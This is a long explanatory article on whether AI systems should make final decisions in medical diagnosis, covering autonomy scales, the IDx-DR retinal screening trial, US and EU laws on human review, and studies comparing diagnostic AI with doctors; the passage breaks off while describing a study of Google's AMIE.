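# Whether AI should make final decisions in medical diagnosis and other high-stakes fields

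## What it means to have the final decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read medical images, estimate a patient's risk of disease and draft orders for tests and drugs. In most clinics a doctor or nurse still approves what follows, and some laws require this. For a few narrow tasks, the patient's care proceeds on the software's result without anyone's approval. Doctors, lawyers and ethicists disagree about whether this practice should spread, in medicine and in other fields where a wrong decision can deprive someone of health, liberty or income. They disagree partly about how well the systems perform, and partly because people on both sides use the phrase "final decision" loosely.

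### One photograph, four arrangements

A woman with diabetes goes to her primary care clinic for a routine visit. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, often before the patient notices anything, but fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). So a clinic assistant photographs her retinas during the visit.

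The doctor could read the photographs alone and decide whether the patient needs an eye specialist. Software could also analyse them, and the doctor could weigh its output against her own reading. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes two usual forms of this second arrangement, in which the doctor sees the output either after reviewing the case or from the start. In a third arrangement, the software books the referral or marks the patient as clear for a year, and the entry takes effect that evening unless a doctor cancels it. In a fourth, the software's result takes effect at once.

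The fourth arrangement is close to existing practice. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a retinal test that gives a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software returns one of two results: refer the patient to an eye care professional, or rescreen in 12 months.

A final decision settles what happens in a particular case unless someone later reopens it. Retinal screening software makes such a decision mainly when it finds nothing. If the result is "rescreen in 12 months", the patient goes home, and it may be a year before anyone looks at her retinas again unless her sight gets worse. If the result is "refer", a specialist examines her, makes the diagnosis and discusses treatment. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* accordingly describes the test as a way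 of finding people who need a specialist, not as a source of final diagnoses.

### Finding, choosing and answering

People who argue about AI and diagnosis often fail to distinguish between finding the diagnosis, choosing what to do, and being answerable for the decision. Finding the diagnosis is a matter of fact, such as whether a retina has more than mild disease. Choosing what to do also requires a judgment about what the patient wants, which risks she will accept and what else is wrong with her, so two patients with identical retinas can reasonably choose differently. Being answerable means having to explain the decision afterwards and bear the consequences if it was wrong.

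Different parties can make a finding, act on it, and bear liability for it. With IDx-DR, the software makes the finding, the clinic arranges the referral, and the manufacturer assumes liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an innovative but exceptional arrangement. A National Law Review analysis of new American billing proposals found the question of who is responsible for a harmful AI output largely unanswered.

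The separation matters because people often use an argument about one of the three to settle another. Evidence that software finds a disease more reliably than doctors do is not enough to show that it should choose the treatment. The need for someone to be answerable also doesn't show, by itself, that a person must decide every case, since hospitals already answer for laboratory machines whose individual readings no doctor checks.

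### A signature and a real choice

Authority over a decision can be formal or effective. A doctor has formal authority over a case when the rules require her signature. She has effective authority when she could realistically decide otherwise, which requires time to examine the case, information to judge it by and the power to change the result. Human review means that a person examines an AI output in a particular case and has the power to change it before it takes effect. A reviewer can have formal authority with very little effective authority.

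Suppose a clinic network asks one doctor to sign 300 retinal reports in an hour, which gives her 12 seconds for each. A software executive writing in TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy* describes the same problem in accounts departments, where people who face a few hundred recommendations before lunch click through them without reviewing them. He has a product to sell and is not writing about medicine, but the arithmetic would probably be the same in a hospital. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing governance frameworks do not clearly define what level of review remains meaningful as systems become more autonomous.

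More time would not always help. Primary care doctors may not feel comfortable evaluating a retina, as Abràmoff and colleagues point out, and that is much of the reason for putting the test in their clinics. A rule requiring such a doctor to countersign every result would give her formal authority over the finding but hardly any effective authority. She would still have real authority over the next step, since she could refer a patient who had complained of blurred vision to a specialist whatever the software reported.

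Someone who never meets the patient can also have effective authority. Whoever sets the software's cut-off, the point at which signs of disease lead to a referral, influences the result for every patient.

### Where approval of the single case disappears

An autonomous system, in the plain sense of the term, is an AI system whose output takes effect without a person approving that particular case. Published scales divide the territory more finely. In November 2026 Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, proposed five levels:

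- A0, informational support: the software supplies information.
- A1, advisory decision support: it recommends something.
- A2, human-confirmed execution: it prepares an action ready to carry out, such as a completed referral order, and a person must authorise that order before it goes out.
- A3, bounded delegated action: it carries out actions within set limits, and nobody authorises the individual case at the time.
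- A4, adaptive autonomous management: software that set and kept revising each patient's screening schedule by itself might be an example.

A level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so the same software can have different levels in different clinics. IDx-DR could be at A1 where a doctor reads every photograph and at A3 where the assistant hands the patient her result.

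Two of the steps matter most. Between A1 and A2, the software starts to produce outputs that take effect if someone releases them, and Liu and Liu require "explicit, informed, case-specific authorization" for the release. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* draws a similar line between drafting a set of orders for a clinician's approval and placing an order. The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary, after which individual cases no longer need approval. On a strict reading of Liu and Liu's wording, the third arrangement for the retinal photograph, in which the result stands unless a doctor cancels it, is already past that boundary, because a doctor who says nothing has not explicitly authorised anything. The 12-second signature is also doubtful because it is explicit but hardly informed, so a workflow that its designers call A2 may run as A3 in practice.

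The scale is a proposal, illustrated with documented systems and hypothetical scenarios. Liu and Liu say that independent researchers still have to test whether different assessors would assign the same level to the same system. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also places the critical transition between advice and delegated execution. Agreement between two conceptual schemes is weak evidence, but it suggests that the boundary reflects more than Liu and Liu's preferences.

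American billing rules use the word "autonomous" differently, which causes much confusion. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the CPT codes that American clinics use to bill for services. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which an editorial panel revised in May 2026, sorts AI software by its output and the role of that output in care. Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data without a score or an interpretation, and a doctor must interpret the data. Augmentative software derives a new measure, such as a risk score or an estimate of blood flow in a coronary artery, but draws no independent conclusion. Autonomous software interprets its measurements and reaches a conclusion without a doctor's involvement.

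The autonomous class has three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or an action, and a doctor must judge whether to implement or reject it. At Level II, an action will go ahead unless the doctor stops it, and the doctor first gets a reasonable opportunity to do so, for instance through an alert. At Level III, the software starts the action itself, and the action continues unless a doctor intervenes.

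A table in the National Law Review lists the billing code for automated retinal imaging in the autonomous class at Level I. A service can therefore count as autonomous for payment while a doctor still decides whether to act on each result. Level I corresponds roughly to A1 or A2 in Liu and Liu's terms, and the delegation boundary falls in the middle of the AMA's autonomous class. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that the panel has accepted 43 AI-classified codes, up from one in 2021, but that count doesn't measure how many clinical decisions people have handed over. Richard Frank, who co-chaired the group that drafted the classification, says in the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* that autonomous devices will remain subject to the judgment of the individual patient's physician.

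### Two ways to be wrong

Any argument about who should decide soon turns to error rates, and a single accuracy figure hides too much. The IDx-DR trial shows why. Staff at ten primary care sites photographed people with diabetes who had no known retinopathy, and expert readers at an independent centre, working from better photographs, determined who had more than mild disease. For the 819 people with usable results from both, Abràmoff and colleagues reported these counts:

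| | Software: refer | Software: rescreen in 12 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Disease absent | 65 | 556 | 621 |
| Total | 238 | 581 | 819 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test or reader correctly identifies, here 173 of 198 (87%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom they correctly clear, here 556 of 621 (about 90%). Prevalence is the share of the whole group with the condition, here 198 of 819 (24%).

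The 25 people in the top row whom the software told to rescreen are missed cases, or false negatives. The 65 below the 173 are false alarms, or false positives. A false alarm causes a patient some worry and a trip to a specialist, who then corrects the mistake. No specialist reviews a missed case, because the patient is told only to come back for screening in a year. Lowering the software's cut-off for referral catches more disease but also sends more healthy people to the specialist.

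Counts also don't show how serious each miss was. The software flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, so most of the 25 people it missed had milder forms. But the table leaves out 33 people whose images the software could not use, and 10 of them had the disease.

Patients and doctors usually want to know how likely a given result is to be right. Of the 238 people whom the software referred, 173 had the disease, or 73%. Of the 581 it cleared, 556 were free of it, or 96%. Statisticians call these shares the positive and negative predictive values, and they depend heavily on prevalence. *How to Ease the Pain* applies the same test, with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, to two groups of 1,000 people. Where half the group has the condition, the test correctly flags 450 people and raises 100 false alarms, so 82% of its positives are right. Where only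 5% have it, the test correctly flags 45 people and raises 190 false alarms, so 19% of its positives are right.

Real trials show the effect as well. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a newer retinal system. Several of the researchers work for the system's manufacturer. In the first study, sensitivity was 93% and specificity 91%, both higher than in the IDx-DR trial. But with prevalence at 12%, about half the IDx-DR figure, only 60% of positive results were correct. Partway through their trial, the IDx-DR investigators had deliberately recruited people with poorly controlled blood sugar to ensure enough cases to measure. Prevalence was 19% among the 500 analysed participants who joined outside that effort. Ranking the two systems by the share of positive results that were correct would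 put them in the wrong order.

Sensitivity and specificity vary less from one clinic to another. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating them as stable for practical purposes, but acknowledges that study design and the mix of patients can change them.

### What the two sides want

Some writers want people to keep authority over certain decisions however well AI performs. Becker's Hospital Review's *Beyond the Exam* argues for this in some areas of clinical judgment, on the ground that no examination shows whether a system can be held accountable as a doctor can. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* would keep a clinician as the final decision-maker for diagnosis and treatment generally. Others want authority to follow measured performance. A viewpoint published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI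 framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, predicts that in cognitive tasks AI alone will probably give better care than doctors alone or doctors working with AI. If that is right, requiring a human decision would harm patients' health. Its authors include medical ethicists at the University of Pennsylvania, the head of an AI health company and a prominent technology investor. Many people hold positions in between. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* would let AI act alone on a defined subset of cases. The AMA's non-binding framework of October 2026, as Kallur summarises it in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, holds that AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance, while accountability goes to whoever had the control and knowledge to prevent harm. A hospital could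 accept all of that and still keep every system at A1 or A2, because Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional even where the evidence would support it.

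## What the law reserves for people today

The rules that people often describe as bans on AI decisions differ widely. According to a law-firm overview published on Mondaq in 2026, 21 American states had enacted 33 health-related AI laws by the end of 2025, several of which it groups as prohibitions on "AI-only clinical decisions". Some rules forbid software from doing a licensed professional's work alone. Others require a clinic to protect the professional's ability to judge, give the affected person the right to have a human look at the decision, or require manufacturers to build systems that people can oversee. Only a few require a person to approve each case.

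### Work that needs a licence

The most basic restriction, which doesn't mention AI, is that only a natural person with a licence may practise medicine under California's Medical Practice Act. AI therefore may not diagnose or treat a patient, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The Act does allow physicians to use software as a tool. They don't have to meet the patient or speak to her live, provided that remote care meets the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful physician would do in the same circumstances. A Californian doctor can therefore rely heavily on software if a careful colleague would, but she can't let it practise medicine in her place.

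Illinois went further for psychotherapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, usually known by its bill number, HB 1806, took effect in August 2025. Companies may not offer therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional in turn may not allow AI to do any of four things:

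- "make independent therapeutic decisions";
- interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication;
- generate recommendations or treatment plans "without review and approval by the licensed professional";
- "detect emotions or mental states".

The ban on independent decisions and the approval requirement for treatment plans both concern who makes the final decision. A therapist may use a treatment plan drafted by software if she reviews and approves it. This is roughly level A2 on Liu and Liu's scale. The other restrictions apply even when a therapist makes the final decisions. Software may not comfort a client, even if the therapist approves every sentence, or detect that a client is depressed, even if the therapist makes every decision about treatment.

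A therapist may still use AI for scheduling, billing, record-keeping and the analysis of anonymised data, as long as she keeps full responsibility for it. If the software works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first agree in writing. Violations can cost up to $10,000 each. The Act exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. Its definition of a licensed professional also excludes physicians, so the four limits, as written, do not apply to a psychiatrist with a medical degree.

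### When an insurer refuses to pay

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, restricts how health insurers use AI. When a doctor asks a health plan to authorise a scan or an operation, the plan may refuse on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide that question, and they must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

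The statute prescribes what the reviewer has to look at, which makes it more demanding than the ban on determinations based solely on AI that Mondaq's overview describes. A physician who glanced at a software score and signed the refusal would not have made the decision as the statute requires, even though a human was involved.

Plan staff without a clinical licence may approve a request, but only a clinician may refuse or modify one. The sentence on AI tools doesn't mention approvals either, so a plan can probably let software approve requests automatically. This is uncertain because the next sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for professionals. Stricter rules for refusals make sense if the legislature's main worry was patients going without care, since a mistaken refusal can deprive a patient of treatment, while a mistaken approval costs the plan money.

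SB 1120 also leaves a person answerable. When a plan refuses a request in writing, it must give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Under the California Department of Insurance's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), insurers must open their tools to the department's inspection and periodically review how the tools perform. Maryland, Texas, Arizona, Connecticut and Nebraska have passed comparable laws, according to Mondaq's overview.

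### California's AB 1979

California's governor signed a broader law, AB 1979, on 30 September 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027. It binds health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), forbids them to use AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for a licensed person. It also forbids them to use AI to direct, guide, supervise or instruct unlicensed staff in performing such a function. Without this second prohibition, a clinic could have an unlicensed assistant follow the software's instructions and claim that a human had done the work.

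The law also requires the organisation to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a decision support system informs a patient's care. It exempts reminders, record updates and other communication that involves no professional judgment, and its definition of decision support excludes appointment booking and payment processing.

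AB 1979 does not list the functions that need a licence, so the scope of its prohibitions depends on other statutes. The new section has no exemption for software that the FDA has authorised. If the retinal test's "rescreen in 12 months" amounts to a diagnosis, a clinic that lets that result stand by itself will be breaking the law from January. The clinic could reply that the test is only for screening, that its result is much like a laboratory value, and that the patient's doctor still makes the diagnosis. Both readings seem arguable, and the text does not settle which is correct.

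Legislators weakened the bill twice before reaching the final wording. An early version would have barred AI from replacing a licensed professional's judgment, but it met significant opposition. By 23 April 2026, according to the Medical Board of California, the bill instead required clinics to ensure that "no clinical decision is based solely on the output" of a decision support system. It also required a professional to exercise independent judgment when reviewing and approving any decision based on such output. "Clinical decision" was a broad term that included assessing a patient, educating her family and communicating with a colleague taking over her care.

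The amendments of 2 July deleted the "based solely" clause, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). They also replaced the requirement that a professional exercise judgment with a requirement that she keep the ability to exercise it. If a doctor accepted a software recommendation on a drug dose and considered nothing else, her clinic would have violated the April wording, because the decision rested on the output alone. The clinic would probably comply with the final wording if she had effective authority to refuse. The clinic network with the 12-second signatures would probably violate both versions.

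But the legislature retreated less than the deletion suggests. It dropped the requirement that every AI-informed decision have some further basis, but the July version expressly prohibits AI from performing a licensed function by itself. The Medical Board's summary of the April version contains no such general ban.

Opponents had argued that the bill was too rigid and failed to distinguish AI that informs clinical decisions from AI that replaces them. The July changes partly addressed these objections, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the hospitals' final position as neutral. Mia Bonta, who wrote the bill, had defended it partly by citing an experiment in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they worked with a biased model. She took this to show that having a human in the loop is not a complete solution. That is an awkward argument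 for a law that relies so much on professional judgment, although it does support a duty to protect that judgment rather than merely require a clinician's signature.

Enforcement also became milder. The April version allowed civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but the enacted section sets no such figure. Its main duties fall on organisations, but the clearest sanction is for individual physicians, who answer to the state's medical boards if they violate it. Licensing boards can seek an injunction where a violation amounts to unlicensed practice, and other remedies under existing law remain open.

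### The right to a human, and a score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle. An organisation can therefore violate it even if the person concerned never objects.

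An automated decision is lawful under three exceptions: a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. In each case the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. That intervention may come only after the decision has taken effect, so Article 22 can allow an autonomous system whose decisions people can appeal.

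Health data are specially protected, so automated decisions in medicine face an extra condition. They may use these data only with the patient's explicit consent or where a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards are required in either case. A European clinic that wanted to give a patient retinal results without a doctor's involvement therefore could not rely on its contract with her alone. An argument that the screening result is not a significant decision looks weak when the result determines whether she sees a specialist this year.

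Much then depends on the word "solely". SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, gave a bank negative information about a woman identified as OQ, and the bank then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the underlying data. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the banks decided whom to lend to.

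The Court disagreed and held that calculating a score is itself the automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation of its scoring, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the result. The Court left the German judges to assess whether national law supplied a valid exception.

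In *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information applied the judgement's reasoning to AI, such as software that sorts job applications or identifies patients who would suit a medical study. The software's output may look like a suggestion but still count as the decision if it plays a decisive role. To avoid that, the commissioner argues, the person making the final decision needs the expertise and time to scrutinise the output and override it.

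This is one regulator's reading, published on the day of the judgment, and it goes further than the Court did. The SCHUFA case involved two separate companies and an applicant who could get an explanation from neither. A radiologist who uses software within her own hospital is in a different position, particularly if she sees the images herself. Even so, a European hospital can't safely assume that a doctor's signature takes its software outside Article 22. If the doctors almost always follow the output because they can't check it, the hospital's position starts to resemble the banks'.

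### Systems that people can oversee

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the development and use of AI systems, with the strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk. These include diagnostic software that EU medical-device law requires an outside body to assess. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when their own evidence should lead them to reject it.

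None of this obliges a doctor to approve every medical output. Article 14 gives overseers the power to reject an output in any particular situation, but does not require them to examine every situation. The extent of oversight depends on the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. Article 14 does require case-by-case confirmation for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. There is no such rule for diagnosis, so a hospital might comply by having trained staff monitor a system's results, investigate anomalies and switch it off when necessary.

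Article 26 of the AI Act requires the organisation using the system to follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system's operation and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the instructions require a doctor to confirm each reading, the hospital must arrange for that. An organisation that has reason to think the system presents a risk to health or safety must inform the manufacturer and suspend use. The GDPR and national rules on medical practice still apply, so a system could satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act and still violate Article 22 of the GDPR.

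These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that an amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, including emergency patient triage and decisions on public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

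### Software whose reasoning a doctor can check

The FDA doesn't determine who may practise medicine. It determines which software needs its review, and whether a professional can check the software's reasoning is part of that test. Congress wrote the test into law in 2016. Decision support software falls outside the definition of a medical device if it meets all of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
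- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, as opposed to a patient, in decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies these conditions. Software that suggests an antibiotic may need no FDA review if it shows the pharmacist the patient's test results, the guideline it followed and any missing information, because she can work through the same steps and disagree. If the same suggestion came from a model whose workings she could not examine, the software would probably count as a device. An urgent alarm is also unlikely to qualify for the exclusion, because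 nobody has time to check its basis before acting.

The FDA previously tended to treat software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. In its January revision, it says it does not intend to enforce device requirements merely because software offers one option, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Mondaq's overview of the guidance says more bluntly that AI products that directly influence clinical judgment or patient management will probably need FDA review. That is a sensible warning to manufacturers, but it omits the exclusion for software that lets a professional review the basis for its recommendations.

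In effect, a professional's ability to check the software replaces government review before sale. The law doesn't require her to check it in each case. Software that doesn't qualify for this exemption may still be allowed to make the decision without a person. IDx-DR doesn't qualify because it analyses images, but the FDA authorised it as an autonomous test.

### Washington and the states

An American clinic therefore has to satisfy both the FDA and its state, and the federal government has been trying to reduce what the states can demand. In December 2025, the White House issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI rules they considered too burdensome and to work towards a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The order called for reports from the Federal Trade Commission and the Commerce Department by 11 March 2026. On 18 March, Senator Marsha Blackburn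 introduced a bill to codify the order's policy that federal law should displace state AI rules. When Mondaq's overview appeared later in 2026, the agencies had not released the reports and Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law.

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but overriding a state statute takes an act of Congress or a successful court challenge. State rules on medical AI stay binding in the meantime, and California enacted AB 1979 more than nine months after the order. States can also loosen their own rules, as Utah has done for a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions.

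A federal pre-emption law might change less in medicine than its supporters expect. If Congress displaced statutes that single out AI, AB 1979 and parts of HB 1806 would be obvious targets. The Medical Practice Act would be much harder to displace, because it regulates who may practise medicine, whatever tools they use. Unless Congress also overrode state licensing, a California clinic would still need a licensed person to diagnose its patients.

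### The rules side by side

| Rule | Decision covered | Who must act | What remains allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Medical Practice Act (in force) | Diagnosis and treatment | A licensed physician practises medicine | AI as the physician's tool, within the standard of care |
| Illinois HB 1806 (in force since August 2025) | Therapeutic decisions, communication, treatment plans and detection of emotions | A licensed therapist decides, talks to the client and approves any plan | Administrative work, records, and draft plans that the therapist reviews and approves |
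| California SB 1120 (in force since January 2025) | An insurer's refusal, delay or modification of care on grounds of medical necessity | A competent licensed clinician reviews the individual case | AI support for the reviewer; probably automatic approvals |
| California AB 1979 (from 1 January 2027) | Clinical functions that need a licence; care that decision support informs | The clinic keeps AI from doing licensed work alone and protects the provider's ability to judge | AI advice, even as the main basis of a decision, if the provider could have judged otherwise |
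| GDPR Article 22 (in force) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including scores on which others draw strongly | The organisation finds a valid exception and provides human intervention on request | Automated decisions under an exception, with stricter conditions for health data |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Use of high-risk systems, including much diagnostic software | The manufacturer makes oversight possible; the hospital assigns competent overseers | Outputs that nobody approves one by one, if other law and the instructions permit it |
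| FDA decision-support guidance (January 2026) | Which decision support software needs FDA review | The manufacturer lets professionals check the basis of recommendations or meets device requirements | Reviewable software without FDA review; autonomous software that the FDA has authorised |

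## How to tell whether a system outperforms clinicians

A rule that keeps a doctor in charge does patients little harm if she is as good as the software, but may do them great harm if she is much worse. The argument for relaxing such rules therefore depends on claims like Microsoft's in October 2026 that its diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). In 2025, the company's researchers had described the same system as four times as accurate. The software's score hardly changed between the two reports, but the doctors' score rose, apparently because they could now look things up.

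Anyone who reads such a claim should ask five things:

- Which task did the system perform: naming a disease, choosing a test or managing the patient's care?
- Which patients did the researchers include, and whom did they leave out?
- Who was the reference clinician, the human standard in the comparison, and what tools did she have?
- What counted as the right answer, and who decided?
- Did patients fare better?

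### The doctors in the comparison

Microsoft's MAI-DxO runs on a large language model (LLM), software trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. MAI-DxO has the model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to needless expense, and one checks for consistency.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 304 cases in the New England Journal of Medicine, which publishes difficult cases for teaching. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. One language model holds the case file and releases only the information requested. If the file doesn't include a test, the model invents a plausible result. Another model grades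 the final diagnosis.

In its most accurate setting, MAI-DxO got 85.5% of the cases right. Twenty-one doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, attempted the 56 newest cases. They averaged 19.9%, and the best reached 41%. A cheaper setting of the software got 79.9% right at a cost of about $2,400 per case, compared with $2,963 for the doctors, so its higher accuracy wasn't simply the result of more tests.

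All the doctors were generalists, and Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources. This was sensible, since the answers are online, but a doctor at work can look up a rare disease, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. Referral would often be the right decision in cases this hard, and the test gave no credit for it.

The version that Science published in October 2026 fixed part of the problem by including generalists who could consult reference materials. MAI-DxO scored 83.2% on the 304 cases, and these generalists scored 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. A Ukrainian news report, PSM's *ШІ Microsoft перевершив лікарів у тестах на діагностику*, gives a score of 22% for doctors without references. If that figure is right, references narrowed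 a 61-point gap by about 14 points. The doctors still worked alone, and none were specialists. Colleagues would probably have helped, but they would have had to raise the doctors' score by another 47 points to close the gap.

The choice of patients is a more serious limitation. Nobody in the NEJM cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO raises a false alarm. A system that suspected a rare tumour behind every headache might score well on this test but cause serious problems in a family practice. The Science version added 325 records of emergency patients, on which the system scored 80.3% and doctors 46.8%. These cases are more ordinary, but the hospital had admitted all the patients, so they too were sicker than most people who see a doctor.

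### Second opinions from written notes

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 model on several kinds of written case in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Science, April 2026). On 143 NEJM cases, o1 included the correct diagnosis in its list of possibilities 78.3% of the time and ranked it first 52% of the time. The largest gap between the model and doctors was on five written problems about what to do next for a patient. The model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using conventional resources, whose answers came from an earlier study.

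The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three points, the model and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) each listed possible diagnoses from the information then available. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives the share of patients for whom the list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

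| Moment in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, these percentages correspond to 51 patients for o1 and 42 and 38 for the doctors. The differences were statistically significant at the first two moments but not at admission. Two doctors are a small sample of the profession, and their results differed by as much as nine percentage points.

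The task was narrower than some of the publicity implied. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to a press release that said the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The model had given second opinions on diagnoses and had not managed patients in real time. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions are often about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, rather than the exact diagnosis.

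The model also depended on other people's examinations. It received only text, so its input would mention that a patient was grey and sweating only if someone had noticed this and typed it. A hospital that replaced the person who examines the patient would lose some of the notes o1 relied on, and the experiment does not show how well the model would perform without them.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system catches the diseases that a doctor must not overlook. On a set of teaching cases, o1's initial list included a median of 92% of these "cannot-miss" diagnoses, not significantly more than doctors or the older GPT-4 model included. This result is probably more relevant to whether software should make final decisions than o1's lead on the NEJM cases.

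Some of the NEJM cases may also have been in the model's training data. Its accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before that data ended and 73.5% on later ones. The difference could easily be chance, but the reported percentages imply only 34 later cases, too few to rule out a substantial effect. Six other cases had never been public. On these, o1's median score was 97%, against 74% for doctors with conventional resources, but the estimated advantage of 20 points narrowly missed statistical significance. Nori and colleagues held back their 56 newest cases until they had finished designing MAI-DxO. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on them as on the earlier cases. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the advantage.

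The published version of the o1 study is more restrained than the 2024 preprint by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. Its title no longer includes "superhuman", and its emergency experiment has 76 patients instead of 79.

### Who decides what the right answer was

The two doctors who scored the emergency lists gave the same score only 54% of the time. Researchers often summarise agreement with a statistic called kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

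kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each call 90% of test plans correct. They would agree on 82% of plans by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 87%, they exceed chance by 5 percentage points out of a possible 18. Kappa is the ratio of the two, or about 0.28. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the emergency scores had a kappa of 0.51, which is usually considered moderate. When scorers disagree this much, a lead of a few points might shrink or grow with another pair of doctors.

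Follow-up can be a better standard than opinion, because later tests and the course of the illness often reveal what was wrong with the patient. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) used follow-up to assess AMIE, Google's system for medical conversations. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a Boston primary care practice typed their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched each conversation live and could stop it. The clinician who saw the patient received the transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, but not its plan for tests and treatment.

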